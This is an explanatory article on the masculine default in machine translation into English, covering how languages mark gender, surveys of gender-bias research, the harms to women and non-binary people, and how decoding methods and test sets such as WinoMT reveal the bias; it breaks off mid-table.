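# The masculine default in machine translation into English and its effects on women and non-binary people

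## How languages mark gender and what English makes a translator add

The Spanish sentence "Es una buena médica" means "She is a good doctor", and three of its four words have feminine endings. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024), a set of test passages for translation software, gives "He is a good doctor" as an example of a wrong English translation.

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software, either a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general language model such as GPT-4. The masculine default is the tendency of MT into English to use masculine forms for a person whose gender the source text leaves unstated, and sometimes for a person the source identifies as a woman. It affects women, whom the English text presents as men, and non-binary people, whose gender identities are outside or between man and woman. It also affects readers, who often cannot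 check the original and so have no reason to doubt the pronoun.

How the error comes about depends on the source language, because languages differ in where they mark gender and how often.

### Three types of language

The survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages into three types and gives the same sentence in a language of each type.

| Type | The sentence | Words that show gender |
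|---|---|---|
| Genderless language (Turkish, Finnish) | O iyi bir arkadaş | None |
| Notional gender language (English, Danish) | She is a good friend / He is a good friend | Pronoun |
| Grammatical gender language (Spanish, Arabic) | Ella es una buena amiga / Él es un buen amigo | Pronoun, article, adjective, noun |

Genderless languages still have some gendered words. Finnish has separate words for sister (*sisko*) and brother (*veli*), and Turkish for mother (*anne*) and father (*baba*). But their pronouns do not mark gender, so Turkish *o* can refer to anyone. Hungarian, Persian and Bengali work the same way.

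English has noun pairs like these too, and a few marked titles such as "actress" and "chairman", but it shows gender mainly in "he", "she" and their other forms. A writer can discuss "the doctor" or "my friend" for some time without indicating whether the person is a man or a woman, but the first "he" or "she" reveals it.

In a grammatical gender language every noun belongs to a class, and other words change their form to agree with it. An object's class is only a convention (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French). For people the class usually matches the person's gender, but Spanish *persona* is feminine whoever the person is. Spanish also traditionally uses the masculine for people of both genders, as Ondoño-Soler and Forcada (2022) point out in *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation*. The masculine noun *médico* sometimes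 takes a feminine article, *la médico*. So a masculine job title in a Spanish text is weaker evidence of a man than a feminine one is of a woman.

Translating the Turkish sentence into English with "he" or "she" adds a fact that the Turkish does not contain, while translating the Spanish one keeps a fact that the Spanish marks four times and the English marks once. In translation out of English, the difficulty moves to nouns and adjectives. Stella (2021), in *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation*, describes an English passage about Marie Curie in which "the distinguished scientist" becomes the masculine *el distinguido científico*. Human translators face this problem too. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and Savoldi and colleagues note that translators into five grammatical gender languages each had to make the cook a man or a woman. Because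 the tasks differ, an error rate measured from English into Spanish cannot substitute for one measured from Spanish into English.

### A pronoun without gender

When the source language doesn't mark gender, the translator has to choose which English pronoun to use. For *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) collected sentences in Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian and had native speakers write the valid English translations of each. The Turkish sentence *Onun yardımı paha biçilmezdi* can be "Her help has been invaluable", "His help has been invaluable" or "Their help has been invaluable". Nothing in the Turkish favours any of these, but a system that returns a single translation still picks one.

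Some nouns pose the same problem. Turkish *yeğen* can mean niece or nephew, and English has no common word for both. "Nibling" exists, but so few people use it that Rarrick and colleagues provide no neutral version in such cases.

The number of possible translations multiplies when a sentence mentions two people. The Turkish sentence *Kardeşine ziyarete gelip gelmeyeceğini sordu* could be "He asked his sister if she would visit", but *kardeş* means only "sibling", and nothing shows the gender of the person asking. Each person can be a woman, a man or unspecified in English, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 valid versions. If the writer adds *kız* ("girl") before *kardeş*, the sibling is a sister, so only the gender of the person asking remains open and three versions are left. "He asked his sister if she would visit" is still a possible translation, but it now contains one guess about gender instead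 of two.

### A clue in the wrong place

Spanish texts often establish a person's gender in a different place from where English needs it. Spanish speakers regularly leave out the subject pronoun, and the possessive *su* can mean "his", "her" or "their". Stella illustrates both with Marie Curie. After a sentence saying that Curie was born in Warsaw, one version continues *Recibió el Premio Nobel* ("received the Nobel Prize"), which is translated as "He received the Nobel Prize". Another continues *Su carrera profesional*, which becomes "His professional career". Neither continuation shows gender. Readers know who is meant from the previous sentence, but traditional neural systems couldn't use that information because they translated each sentence separately.

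The clue can also come late within a single sentence. Robinson and colleagues built a group of Spanish tests around this pattern. One example is *Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria* ("She came right away when she found out because she is a good librarian"). Only the last three Spanish words are feminine, yet a natural English version begins with "She". The system has the whole sentence available, but it has to use the end of the Spanish to choose the first word of the English.

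The doctor example involves some of both. The full passage includes an earlier sentence, *Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró*, which does not mark gender, but the faulty translation uses "he" twice. A system translating one sentence at a time could only have guessed the gender there. It had no need to guess in the next sentence, where *una buena médica* shows that the doctor is a woman.

Translations from genderless languages can fail in the same way, because a noun may show a person's gender even when the pronouns don't. Robinson and colleagues give a Bengali passage that was translated as "Sarah is my aunt. I really like his jokes." The Bengali word for "aunt" shows that Sarah is female, so "his" should be "her."

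### Open-gender and stated-gender sources

What counts as an error in these cases depends on whether the source establishes the person's gender. A source is stated-gender if a noun, a pronoun, an ending or the context makes the gender clear, and open-gender if nothing does. One text can be both, as with the Turkish sentence about the sister, which states her gender but leaves the other person's open.

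When the source doesn't specify a person's gender, "he" is a permissible translation in any one sentence, so bias shows only across many sentences, in how often a system chooses "he" and for whom. But even a single "he" is wrong if the source states that the person is a woman. Robinson and colleagues use "gender mistranslation" for translations that contradict the gender expressed in the source, and they test only for this kind of error.

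Earlier drafts of their paper used the word "misgendering". They changed it after reviewers commented, agreeing that the word matters most to people with trans or non-binary identities. Misgendering means referring to a person in a way that does not reflect their gender identity, and it can happen without any mistranslation. If a Turkish speaker says *O bir doktor* about a woman, the translation "He is a doctor" is consistent with the Turkish sentence but still misgenders her.

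Researchers differ on whether to treat a personal name as evidence of gender. Rarrick and colleagues do not, so they give versions with "her", "his" and "their" for a sentence about Beyza not finishing dinner, although Beyza is usually a woman's name. Stella counts "He received the Nobel Prize" as an error even though the preceding Spanish sentence identifies Curie only by name. Both rules are reasonable, since Marie Curie is known to be a woman and a stranger called Beyza might not be one. But the same output could pass under one rule and fail under the other, which matters when comparing scores.

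### Masculine default and stereotyping

Stereotyping means choosing a gender by social association, which can produce "she" as well as "he". Johnson (2020) reports in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that the system historically translated the Turkish for "He/she is a doctor" into the masculine and the Turkish for "He/she is a nurse" into the feminine. A masculine default alone would have made both translations masculine. Rarrick and colleagues similarly show a system using "she" for a person of unstated gender in a sentence about child care.

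Both tendencies lead to "he" in the doctor sentence, so its translation can't show which one was responsible. In the nurse sentence, the association leads to "she" and the default to "he", so the pronoun in the translation suggests which tendency was stronger. Sentences with no strong association, such as those about somebody eating lunch or arriving early, are also useful. Researchers who tested only sentences about doctors and engineers would find many uses of "he" but couldn't tell which tendency caused them.

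The two tendencies affect people differently. Both make "he" more likely for a woman who is a doctor, while a woman who is a nurse may get the right pronoun for a bad reason. A man who is a nurse may become "she". Robinson and colleagues found that every system they tested did worse where the correct pronoun was "she". But neither tendency explains one of their examples, a German passage about a male professor that was translated with "she" even though the source uses the pronoun *er* ("he").

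People make such assumptions without software. Savoldi and colleagues report that Danish speakers tend to use *han* ("he") when they speak of judges as an occupation, although the noun *dommer* does not mark the judge as a man.

### Singular they

English can avoid the guess with singular "they", which refers to one person. Speakers use it when they don't know the person's gender or have no reason to mention it, as in "Somebody left their umbrella." It can also be a particular person's pronoun, as it is for many non-binary people. Others use a neopronoun, a newer pronoun such as "xe" or "ze". Spanish speakers who want the same effect have to change more of the sentence, because noun and adjective endings carry gender too. Savoldi and colleagues give the new forms *buene amigue*, in place of *buena amiga* or *buen amigo*.

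When the source text leaves a person's gender open, "they" is the only common English pronoun for that person that adds no information about gender. "They" can also be the pronoun of a non-binary person, in which case it does convey something about the person, and replacing it with "he" or "she" is a translation error. An English reader may not be able to tell which use is meant.

English "they" can also leave the number of people unclear. Turkish has *o* for one person and *onlar* for several, but "they" covers both. Rarrick and colleagues give "They gave them their umbrella" as the neutral counterpart of "She gave her her umbrella", but it could describe two people or two groups. Because of this ambiguity, the researchers left English sentences with neutral pronouns out of the starting translations in their experiments on rewriting. Swapping the pronoun alone also does not always produce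 correct English, because the verb may have to change as well ("she is", "they are").

"They" also fits poorly where the source specifies that a person is a man or a woman. When Rarrick and colleagues asked GPT-4 for neutral versions, it sometimes produced sentences like "the man has something under their coat". The Turkish or Persian noun already shows that the person is a man, and "their" may leave an English reader unsure whose coat it is.

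### Schiebinger's interview

In the best-known case, Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, gave interviews to Spanish newspapers in Madrid in March 2011 and put the articles through Google Translate when she got home. In *Gendered innovations*, Schiebinger (2014) recalls finding "he says", "he wrote" and occasionally "it says". Spanish verbs such as *dice* ("says") and *escribió* ("wrote") need no subject and show no gender, so the system had to supply a pronoun, which would also explain the occasional "it".

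Savoldi and colleagues retell the story and add that the text referred to her in the feminine several times. Neither of Schiebinger's 2014 accounts mentions this, but it is plausible because a Spanish journalist would find it hard to profile a woman professor without writing *profesora* or *historiadora*. If they are right, the articles stated her gender and the pronouns were mistranslations.

Schiebinger (2014) made the criticism in a column in *Nature* that March, writing that Google Translate "has a male default". She attributed this to the greater frequency of "he" on the web and called the bias largely unconscious. *Machine Translation*, a case study from her project, cites research from 2007 on the overuse of masculine pronouns, even for people whom the text identifies as women. It also argues against balancing "he" and "she" in the training text, because this would only cause systems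 to give women and men the wrong gender at random; a system has to work out the gender of each person mentioned. This objection is sound when the source text indicates the person's gender, but it offers less help with *o*, which gives the system no gender to work out.

In a 2019 talk, Schiebinger argued that the error reinforces itself because each wrong "he said" adds to the masculine pronouns on the web, as reported in *Gender and sex analysis opens up new horizons for research and innovation* (Arantes, 2019). This is possible, but she didn't estimate how large the effect is.

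Londa Schiebinger told Google's engineers about the masculine default at a Harvard workshop in the summer of 2012. By her account, they listened for about 20 minutes and then said, "We can fix that!" In Mètode's later *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*, she said the fix was still coming. In *Design AI so that it's fair*, Zou and Schiebinger (2018) reported that Google Translate still often turned phrases about women in Spanish news articles into "he said" or "he wrote" in English.

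## What the surveys by Savoldi and colleagues found

Beatrice Savoldi, a researcher at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, Italy, has led three reviews of research on gender bias in MT, published in 2021, 2024 and 2025. For the two later reviews, she and her co-authors also sorted and counted the papers, so a figure such as "105 of 133" is a share of papers, not of wrong translations or of people affected.

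### The 2021 review's definition of bias

The three language types in the previous section come from the 2021 review in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Savoldi and colleagues wanted to give a young field a common framework, because its researchers used "bias" to mean different things. They define bias, explain its causes and classify its harms.

In AI research, bias often means a divergence from an expected value. If a system writes "she" for 10% of engineers and the researcher expected 50%, the gap is the bias, whether or not it harms anyone. Savoldi and colleagues instead draw on Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, under which a biased MT system "systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favor of others".

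This definition requires a pattern, so a single wrong "he" doesn't meet it. It also requires an argument that the pattern is unfair, which means identifying the harm and the people who suffer it.

### The harm framework

Savoldi and colleagues start from Kate Crawford's 2017 distinction between representational harm, which concerns how a group is depicted, and allocational harm, which concerns who gets opportunities and resources. They divide representational harm into under-representation and stereotyping.

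Under-representation makes a group less visible. Women are under-represented when a translation refers to most of the women in a text as men, as in Schiebinger's newspaper interviews, and non-binary people are when a system has no neutral forms for them. For example, someone who searches for a non-binary scientist may land on an automatically translated page full of masculine job titles.

MT can also reduce the differences in how people express themselves. Hovy and colleagues (2020) put online customer reviews through commercial MT systems, then used software to guess each writer's age and gender from the translation. The systems made the writers sound older and more male. Hovy and colleagues did not examine which word choices caused this. Savoldi and colleagues don't name the languages, so it is unclear from their summary whether this happens in translations into English.

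Stereotyping spreads a negative generalisation about a group. The 2021 review gives the example of a system that uses the feminine for "teacher" and the masculine for "lecturer", or switches to the feminine for a lecturer whom the text calls pretty. A translation into English can stereotype a woman even when the pronoun is right. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *È una professoressa* and *È un professore*, Italian sentences that differ only in gender but are translated as "She is a teacher" and "He is a professor".

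Reduced quality of service is the allocational harm in the framework. MT is a resource, and it is less useful to a woman who has to find and correct every masculine reference in her translated biography than to a man with a similar biography, who may have nothing to correct.

One translation can do several of these things at once. Masculine job titles on a woman scientist's page hide her gender, support the idea that scientists are men, and take up her time if she has to correct them.

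### Six studies of biased output

The 2021 review lists six large studies that measured gender bias in machine translation. Prates, Avelar and Lamb's *Assessing gender bias in machine translation* (2019) and a study by Cho and colleagues (2019) tested translation into English. Gonen and Webster (2020), Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) and Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2018) tested translation out of English. The sixth is Hovy's study of customer reviews.

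| Study | Direction | Test material | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prates and colleagues | 12 genderless languages into English | Simple sentences with US job titles | Under-representation, stereotyping |
| Cho and colleagues | Korean into English | Simple sentences with jobs and words such as "kind" | Under-representation, stereotyping |
| Gonen and Webster | English into Russian, Spanish, German and French | Natural sentences that leave gender open | Under-representation, stereotyping |
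| Stanovsky and colleagues | English into grammatical gender languages | Constructed sentences in which a pronoun shows a worker's gender | Under-representation, stereotyping |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | English into ten languages | European Parliament speeches | Quality of service |
| Hovy and colleagues | Not given in the review | Online customer reviews | Under-representation |

All six treat gender as binary. Comparing masculine with feminine output can show that women fare worse than men, but not how non-binary people fare. Savoldi and colleagues knew of one exception in the field, an attempt by Saunders and colleagues (2020) to make a system produce neutral forms. Its results were inconclusive, most likely because the training examples were few and artificial.

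Most of the work on stereotypes also dealt only with occupations. Savoldi and colleagues find this understandable because other disciplines have studied occupational stereotypes, which exist across cultures and are easy to detect in MT. But there are other kinds of stereotype. Cho and colleagues included words for personal qualities, and Stanovsky and colleagues found that adding "pretty" to "the baker" in English pushed systems towards feminine forms in the target language.

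Cho and colleagues also warn that more feminine pronouns do not necessarily mean less bias. If a system adds "she" only for hairdressers, women become more visible in the output, but the stereotype also becomes stronger.

### How many studies involve people

Savoldi and colleagues ended their 2021 review by criticizing research on gender bias in MT because it was still confined to laboratory tests and nobody was measuring progress by people's experience. In *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues checked how far this was still true before running their own experiment on correcting translations from English.

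In April 2024, Savoldi and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, for titles and abstracts that combined words such as "translation" or "MT" with "gender" or "bias". The search returned 251 papers, many of which used "bias" in an unrelated technical sense. After reading through them, the team kept the 105 that dealt with the gender of people in machine translation.

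Only 24 of the 105 involved people in assessing bias:

- 18 used people as evaluators, often expert linguists, who judged the output or checked whether an automatic score agreed with human judgement.
- 5 surveyed users whom the bias might affect.
- 1 was participatory. Gromann and colleagues (2023) worked with several groups of stakeholders on the direction that gender-fair MT should take.

These figures run to the end of 2023. The appendix lists two more papers from early 2024 in which people evaluated output, which leaves 79 papers with no human assessment.

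Evaluators and users can provide different information. A linguist who marks "he" as an error provides information about the system, while the woman it called "he" could explain whether she noticed, whether she minded and how long it took to correct. Savoldi and colleagues contrast the small number of user studies with a survey in which Dev and colleagues (2021) identified MT as an application with a high risk of gender-related harm.

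Even the five user surveys are of limited help in understanding the masculine default in English. All of them looked at non-binary forms alongside feminine and masculine ones. One asked how a system should translate English neopronouns such as "xe" into other languages, which is useful to know but has little to do with how a woman reacts to being called "he".

### The 2025 review

In their 2025 review in the journal *Patterns*, Savoldi and colleagues return to the remark "We can fix that!" in Schiebinger's account of the 2012 workshop, and ask whether anybody did. They begin with a small check from 20 February 2025, when they gave DeepL and Google Translate the Finnish sentences *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja*, in which *hän* can mean "he" or "she". Both systems returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Two sentences can't measure how common the problem is, but they show that it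 still existed in English output.

For the review, the team searched the ACL Anthology again, most recently on 11 December 2024, and followed a standard checklist for systematic reviews. They found 308 papers and kept 133, the earliest from 2016. Two authors then classified each paper under 11 headings.

| Feature | Papers (of 133) |
|---|---|
| Study text only, not speech or images | 123 |
| Study neural MT systems | 119 |
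| Translate sentence by sentence | 118 |
| Treat gender as binary | 105 |
| Include English–German | 58 |
| Propose a remedy | 51 |
| Include English–French | 47 |
| Include English–Spanish | 46 |
| Involve people in measuring bias | 40 |
| Include large language models | 22 |

(The 105 papers that treat gender as binary have nothing to do with the 105 papers in the 2024 review. The numbers just happen to match.)

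Three language pairs dominate the research, and each pair outside the 25 most common appears in only one or two papers. Most papers involve English, usually translating from it into a language with grammatical gender. Of the 11 popular test sets that Savoldi and colleagues list, only three cover translation into English: Cho's Korean set, Multilingual HolisticBias, and the MiTTenS passages described in the previous section.

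Gender errors also occur in translation between languages other than English. Savoldi and colleagues tested an Italian sentence in which a man recalls wanting, as a boy, to be *un ballerino sexy* ("a sexy dancer"). The Italian is masculine throughout, but DeepL and Google Translate used the feminine *Tänzerin* in German, while ChatGPT and Gemini kept the masculine. Here a stereotype overrode the stated gender and produced the opposite error to the masculine default.

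Most of the 105 papers that treat gender as binary do not explain what they mean by gender. Work on non-binary people and inclusive language has grown in recent years. It was at first confined to minor sections of papers but is now increasingly their main subject. Only five papers consider how gender interacts with another characteristic, such as sexual orientation.

Savoldi and colleagues tested one such combination themselves in August 2024. They asked four systems to translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. The girl's partner was masculine in all 12 translations. The boy's partner was masculine in 10 and feminine in two, both from Google Translate. The masculine default probably outweighed the assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman in most cases, since that assumption alone would have made the boy's partner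 feminine every time. The test covered two short English sentences, so it only illustrates how the two tendencies can combine.

In 118 of the papers, the test consists of isolated sentences. Such a test leaves out the difficulty of the Marie Curie passages, where the clue to gender is in an earlier sentence. A system that could have used the context also gets no credit for it.

The number of papers that involve people rose to 40. Of these, 27 had people evaluate output, 12 surveyed affected users, and Gromann's is still the only participatory one. The number of surveys is up from five in the 2024 count, but again all of them deal with non-binary forms as well as feminine and masculine ones.

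Of the 108 papers that explicitly discuss gender bias, 58 consider how it might harm disadvantaged groups. The other 50 treat it as a problem of data or of differences between languages. These 50 papers leave out harm, which the 2021 definition treats as part of what makes a system's behaviour a bias.

### What has improved, and why there is no simple fix

Savoldi and colleagues do find progress. Researchers have founded workshops on the subject, and far more of them now work on it than in 2016. Google Translate and DeepL offer feminine and masculine alternatives for some simple sentences. Large language models can process much longer texts than older systems, so they are more likely to find a clue to a person's gender several sentences away. They are also easier to instruct, and some can produce new gender-inclusive endings in Italian when given a few examples, although results vary a lot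 between models.

Savoldi and colleagues found that none of the proposed remedies was clearly best, and in their view none solves the problem. Each tends to address one part of it, in a few languages, and is evaluated with a test designed for that part. A method that makes a system respect a stated gender may not help with a sentence that leaves gender open.

Offering alternative translations also gets harder as sentences get longer. Savoldi and colleagues cite work on English-to-Italian translation by Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021), in which realistic sentences about several people could have more than ten possible translations. The commercial tools avoid this problem by offering alternatives only for simple sentences, and they leave out neutral versions.

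People don't agree on what an unbiased system would do. In the survey about English neopronouns, for example, respondents disagreed about how to translate them. Social norms and language also keep changing, so a solution that satisfies users now may not in ten years. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that bias is partly a social problem, rooted in existing inequalities, and that no single technical change will remove it.

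This argument is convincing for open-gender sources but less so for stated-gender ones. If a Turkish sentence leaves a doctor's gender open, a user might reasonably want "they", "he or she", or a choice of versions, and better engineering can't establish which is fair. But *una buena médica* refers to a woman, and nobody seriously disputes that English should call her "she". A technical fix for this problem is at least conceivable, though nobody had found a complete one by 2024. The review treats both problems as one, which makes the second look harder to solve than it may be.

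Savoldi and colleagues also take the field's continued growth as a sign that bias remains unsolved. That is weak evidence, since researchers can keep publishing about a problem while it shrinks. The studies that found masculine defaults in language models are better evidence. But none of the three reviews combines error rates from different studies, so they can't show whether wrong masculine pronouns became rarer between 2014 and 2024. The last literature search is also two years old, so the review covers no studies of newer models.

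### Gaps in the coverage

Both counts rely entirely on the ACL Anthology. Savoldi and colleagues defend this choice by saying that the Anthology contains the vast majority of peer-reviewed MT research. For the 2025 review, they also searched the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, and found only one relevant paper.

For translation into English, though, the omissions matter, because so few researchers have studied this direction that losing even a few papers makes a difference. Prates and colleagues published their study of 12 genderless languages in *Neural Computing and Applications*, so it is not among the 105 papers in the 2024 count, although Savoldi and colleagues discussed it at length in 2021. The 2024 count also leaves out *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), which studies how Google Translate translates Hungarian sentences about occupations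 into English. It is unclear from these two examples how many other papers are missing.

Searching a different archive would not have solved the problem. For *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation*, Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki (2024) first searched Web of Science, a general index of academic journals, for "machine translation" and "bias" and got 402 results. They noticed that relevant papers from the ACL Anthology were missing, so they searched there too. Their combined list still lacks a study of Luganda–English translation that appears in the 2024 count by Savoldi and colleagues.

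Like Savoldi and colleagues, Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki found that research concentrated on a few Western European languages. German and Spanish each appeared in 14 of their 34 papers and French in seven, while Amharic, Somali and Hausa appeared in none. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Savoldi and colleagues, because Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki searched specifically for African and European languages and included some papers on kinds of bias unrelated to gender.

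Most of the papers examine how systems choose between masculine and feminine forms such as *médico* and *médica*, because English is usually the source language. They are good evidence that MT favours masculine forms in many languages, but not good evidence of how often it writes "he" when translating into English.

The three reviews also overlap. Savoldi and Luisa Bentivogli co-wrote all three, and the two counts draw on the same archive with similar search terms, so the 105 and 133 papers should not be added together. Savoldi also co-wrote ten of the 105 papers. This is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that the categories and many of the findings come from the same group. In the 2025 review, the authors acknowledge that they are all white and from European backgrounds, and that this may have influenced their choice of examples.

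### What a literature review can establish about harm

A review can show which harms researchers have looked for and which they have neglected, but it can show that a harm occurs only if the studies it covers observed it. Most of these studies observed only the output of software. If a researcher counts 80 uses of "he" in 100 sentences, linking that count to women's self-esteem or careers requires other evidence. The 2021 review takes that evidence mainly from research in psychology and sociolinguistics on language or discrimination in general, not on machine translation.

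The harm framework is therefore best read as a list of plausible effects to investigate. Savoldi and colleagues made much the same point in 2021, writing that representational harms are hard to estimate and that existing tests give only a rough idea of their extent. The shortage of studies with affected people is not evidence that the harm is small, because researchers had mostly not asked them.

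Reduced quality of service is easier to test than the representational harms because researchers can time how long people take to correct a translation and count their changes.

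## Why a translation system writes "he"

The Turkish sentence *O iyi bir arkadaş* does not specify the good friend's gender. Friendship has no strong association with either gender, so a system that repeatedly translates the sentence as "He is a good friend" is probably showing the masculine default. The causes lie in the text the system learned from, the way it turns probabilities into words, and the scores its developers use to judge it.

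A 2021 review by Savoldi and colleagues groups the causes under three headings taken from Friedman and Nissenbaum. Pre-existing bias comes from society's institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from the way developers build, train and test a system. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its developers didn't plan for. The headings overlap. For example, a parliament with few women is a pre-existing inequality, but choosing its speeches as training material is a technical decision.

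### The text it learned from

Machine translation systems learn largely from texts that people have already translated. A common source is Europarl, a collection of European Parliament speeches in many languages. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019) matched the speeches to data on the members and found that women spoke only 32% to 33% of the sentences in each of ten language pairs.

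This imbalance matters most in translation out of English. "I am happy" is *je suis heureux* in French if a man is speaking and *je suis heureuse* if a woman is. The standard English-to-French system that Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained wrote *heureux* for a woman. In translation into English, the speaker's gender rarely shows, because "I" is the same for everyone. Whom the speakers talk about matters more. A woman who tells the Parliament that a commissioner "has given his answer" adds another masculine pronoun to the English text.

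So adding speeches by women until they make up half of the collection would not necessarily balance "he" and "she". Savoldi and colleagues also argue that balancing speakers is not enough, because the bias is partly in how people write about women. They cite Romaine (2001), who searched English texts and found 155 phrases such as "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" but only 14 cases of "male doctor". A system could learn from such texts that a doctor is a man unless the text indicates otherwise, even if the texts mention many women doctors.

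Some evidence suggests that systems learn a general preference for the masculine as well as associations with particular words. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose systems with public training data so that they could compare the output with that data. The words they examined all described the speaker, and the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of uses on average.

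In Spanish, 173 of the 197 feminine words that the main system wrote were more common in the masculine in its training data, so the system was not simply copying the more common form of each word. The speaker's voice could outweigh how often each form appeared in training. When Conti and colleagues removed the audio and left only the component that writes the translation, that component strongly preferred masculine forms. Written Turkish *o* comes with no voice or comparable cue to outweigh this preference.

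### From probabilities to a pronoun

A neural system writes a translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every word in its vocabulary is to come next, given the source sentence and the English it has already written. The simplest selection rule, called greedy decoding, is to pick the most likely word.

Suppose a system gives "he" a probability of 60%, "she" 25% and "they" 15% as the first word of the sentence about the friend. With greedy decoding, 1,000 sentences like this one would all begin with "he", even though "she" and "they" have a combined probability of 40%.

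The alternative is sampling, in which the system picks a word at random according to the probabilities. This would produce about 600 uses of "he", 250 of "she" and 150 of "they". Many systems have a setting called temperature that allows something in between. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values make the most likely word even more likely. At 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, which gives "he" 81%, "she" 14% and "they" 5%. At temperatures close to 0, the result is the same as greedy decoding.

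Developers have a good reason to prefer the likeliest word, because it is right more often. Suppose the friends in these sentences actually use the three pronouns in the proportions 60, 25 and 15. Greedy decoding then gets 60% of them right. Sampling gets only 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% right, because it often gives a person someone else's pronoun. But greedy decoding gets the pronoun wrong for everyone who uses "she" or "they", and for no one else. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would therefore pick the rule that is worse for women and non-binary people.

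Many translation systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once. At each step, it extends them and discards the least probable. At the end, it returns the translation with the highest overall probability. For the sentence about the friend, it might keep both "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend" to the end. But they differ only in the pronoun, so it would usually return the one with the more probable pronoun.

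*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect on translation from German into English. With sampling, the system reproduced 35% of the uses of "she" and 33% of the uses of "her" in the human translations. With beam search, it reproduced 4% and 2%. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often than sampling did, and never made the opposite replacement. German has different words for "he" and "she", so many of the German sentences probably stated the person's gender.

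The comparison is somewhat unfair to beam search. Roberts and colleagues wanted the two sets of translations to have the same BLEU score, a measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Beam search normally scores much higher, so they trained that system for only a third of one pass through the data and trained the sampling system fully. Some of the missing "she"s may therefore result from too little training.

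The results for fully trained systems are better evidence. Lowering the temperature or switching to beam search shifted the output towards whichever pronoun was more common in the training data. That was the masculine in translation from German and French into English, and *sie* in translation from English into German, where it is very common because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". So decoding can turn a moderate preference for the masculine in the data into a much stronger one in the translations, but it doesn't create that preference.

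### When the source says "she"

If systems used the masculine only when the source left gender unstated, a clear "she" in the source would prevent it. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the best-known test of this. It consists of 3,888 English sentences, most of which mention two people by their occupations and use a pronoun for one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have *la doctora*. The set has almost equal numbers of men and women, and of stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles.

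Stanovsky and colleagues translated the sentences into eight languages with grammatical gender: Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German. A program then found the translated occupation and identified its gender. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the program 87% of the time on average.

Google Translate gave the right gender in 53.1% of the Spanish translations and 39.6% of the Italian ones. Microsoft Translator had the best result of any system, 74.1% in German. These scores are low, since a system that made every worker masculine would get about 47%. A score can fall below that because the scoring program counts a translation as wrong if it can't detect a gender. Every commercial system did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job.

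In one sentence, a janitor dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google Translate's Spanish version correctly used *ella* ("she") but made the baker a man, *el panadero*. The system had translated the pronoun without using it to determine the baker's gender. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's, accuracy in Spanish rose to 63.5%, so adding a stereotyped adjective sometimes led to the correct gender when the pronoun alone had not.

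WinoMT's sentences are artificial, and the systems tested date from 2019. It also tests translation from English, where the difficulty is carrying gender from a pronoun to a noun. The Turkish sentence *O iyi bir arkadaş* ("he or she is a good friend") doesn't indicate gender at all. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) introduced WinoMT-Hindi for testing translation into English. It contains 704 Hindi sentences in which verbs, adjectives and postpositions show a worker's gender. Translations into English are simpler to score, because a program only has to look for "he" or "she" and their other forms.

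### Ignoring a clue or starting from "he"

A correct answer on WinoMT doesn't prove that the system used the pronoun. A system that always translates "librarian" as feminine will get "the librarian ... she" right without using "she".

*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tests translation from English into Italian with pairs of sentences that are identical except that one has "he" and the other has "she". The system gets credit only if it translates both correctly, for example by writing *il bibliotecario* for the male librarian and *la bibliotecaria* for the female one. A system that always used the masculine would get half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs.

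The three systems tested did much worse on this measure. OPUS-MT's score fell from 42.6% on the ordinary test to 6% on pairs, NLLB-200's from 57.0% to 30% and mBART's from 60.9% to 38%. Most of the correct pairs involved jobs associated with women. All three systems could translate a librarian as a man when the sentence used "he", but none translated a mechanic as a woman when it used "she".

This shows that the systems often ignore the clue, but it doesn't show what they would do without one. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a neutral version of WinoMT that replaces "he" and "she" with "they". No gendered translation of these sentences is more correct than another, so the proportion of masculine forms shows the system's prior preference.

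They tested three related language models of the same size, again translating from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow instructions for translation tasks.

| Model | Masculine when the English has "they" | Feminine when the English has "they" | Both sentences of a pair correct |
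|---|---|---|---|
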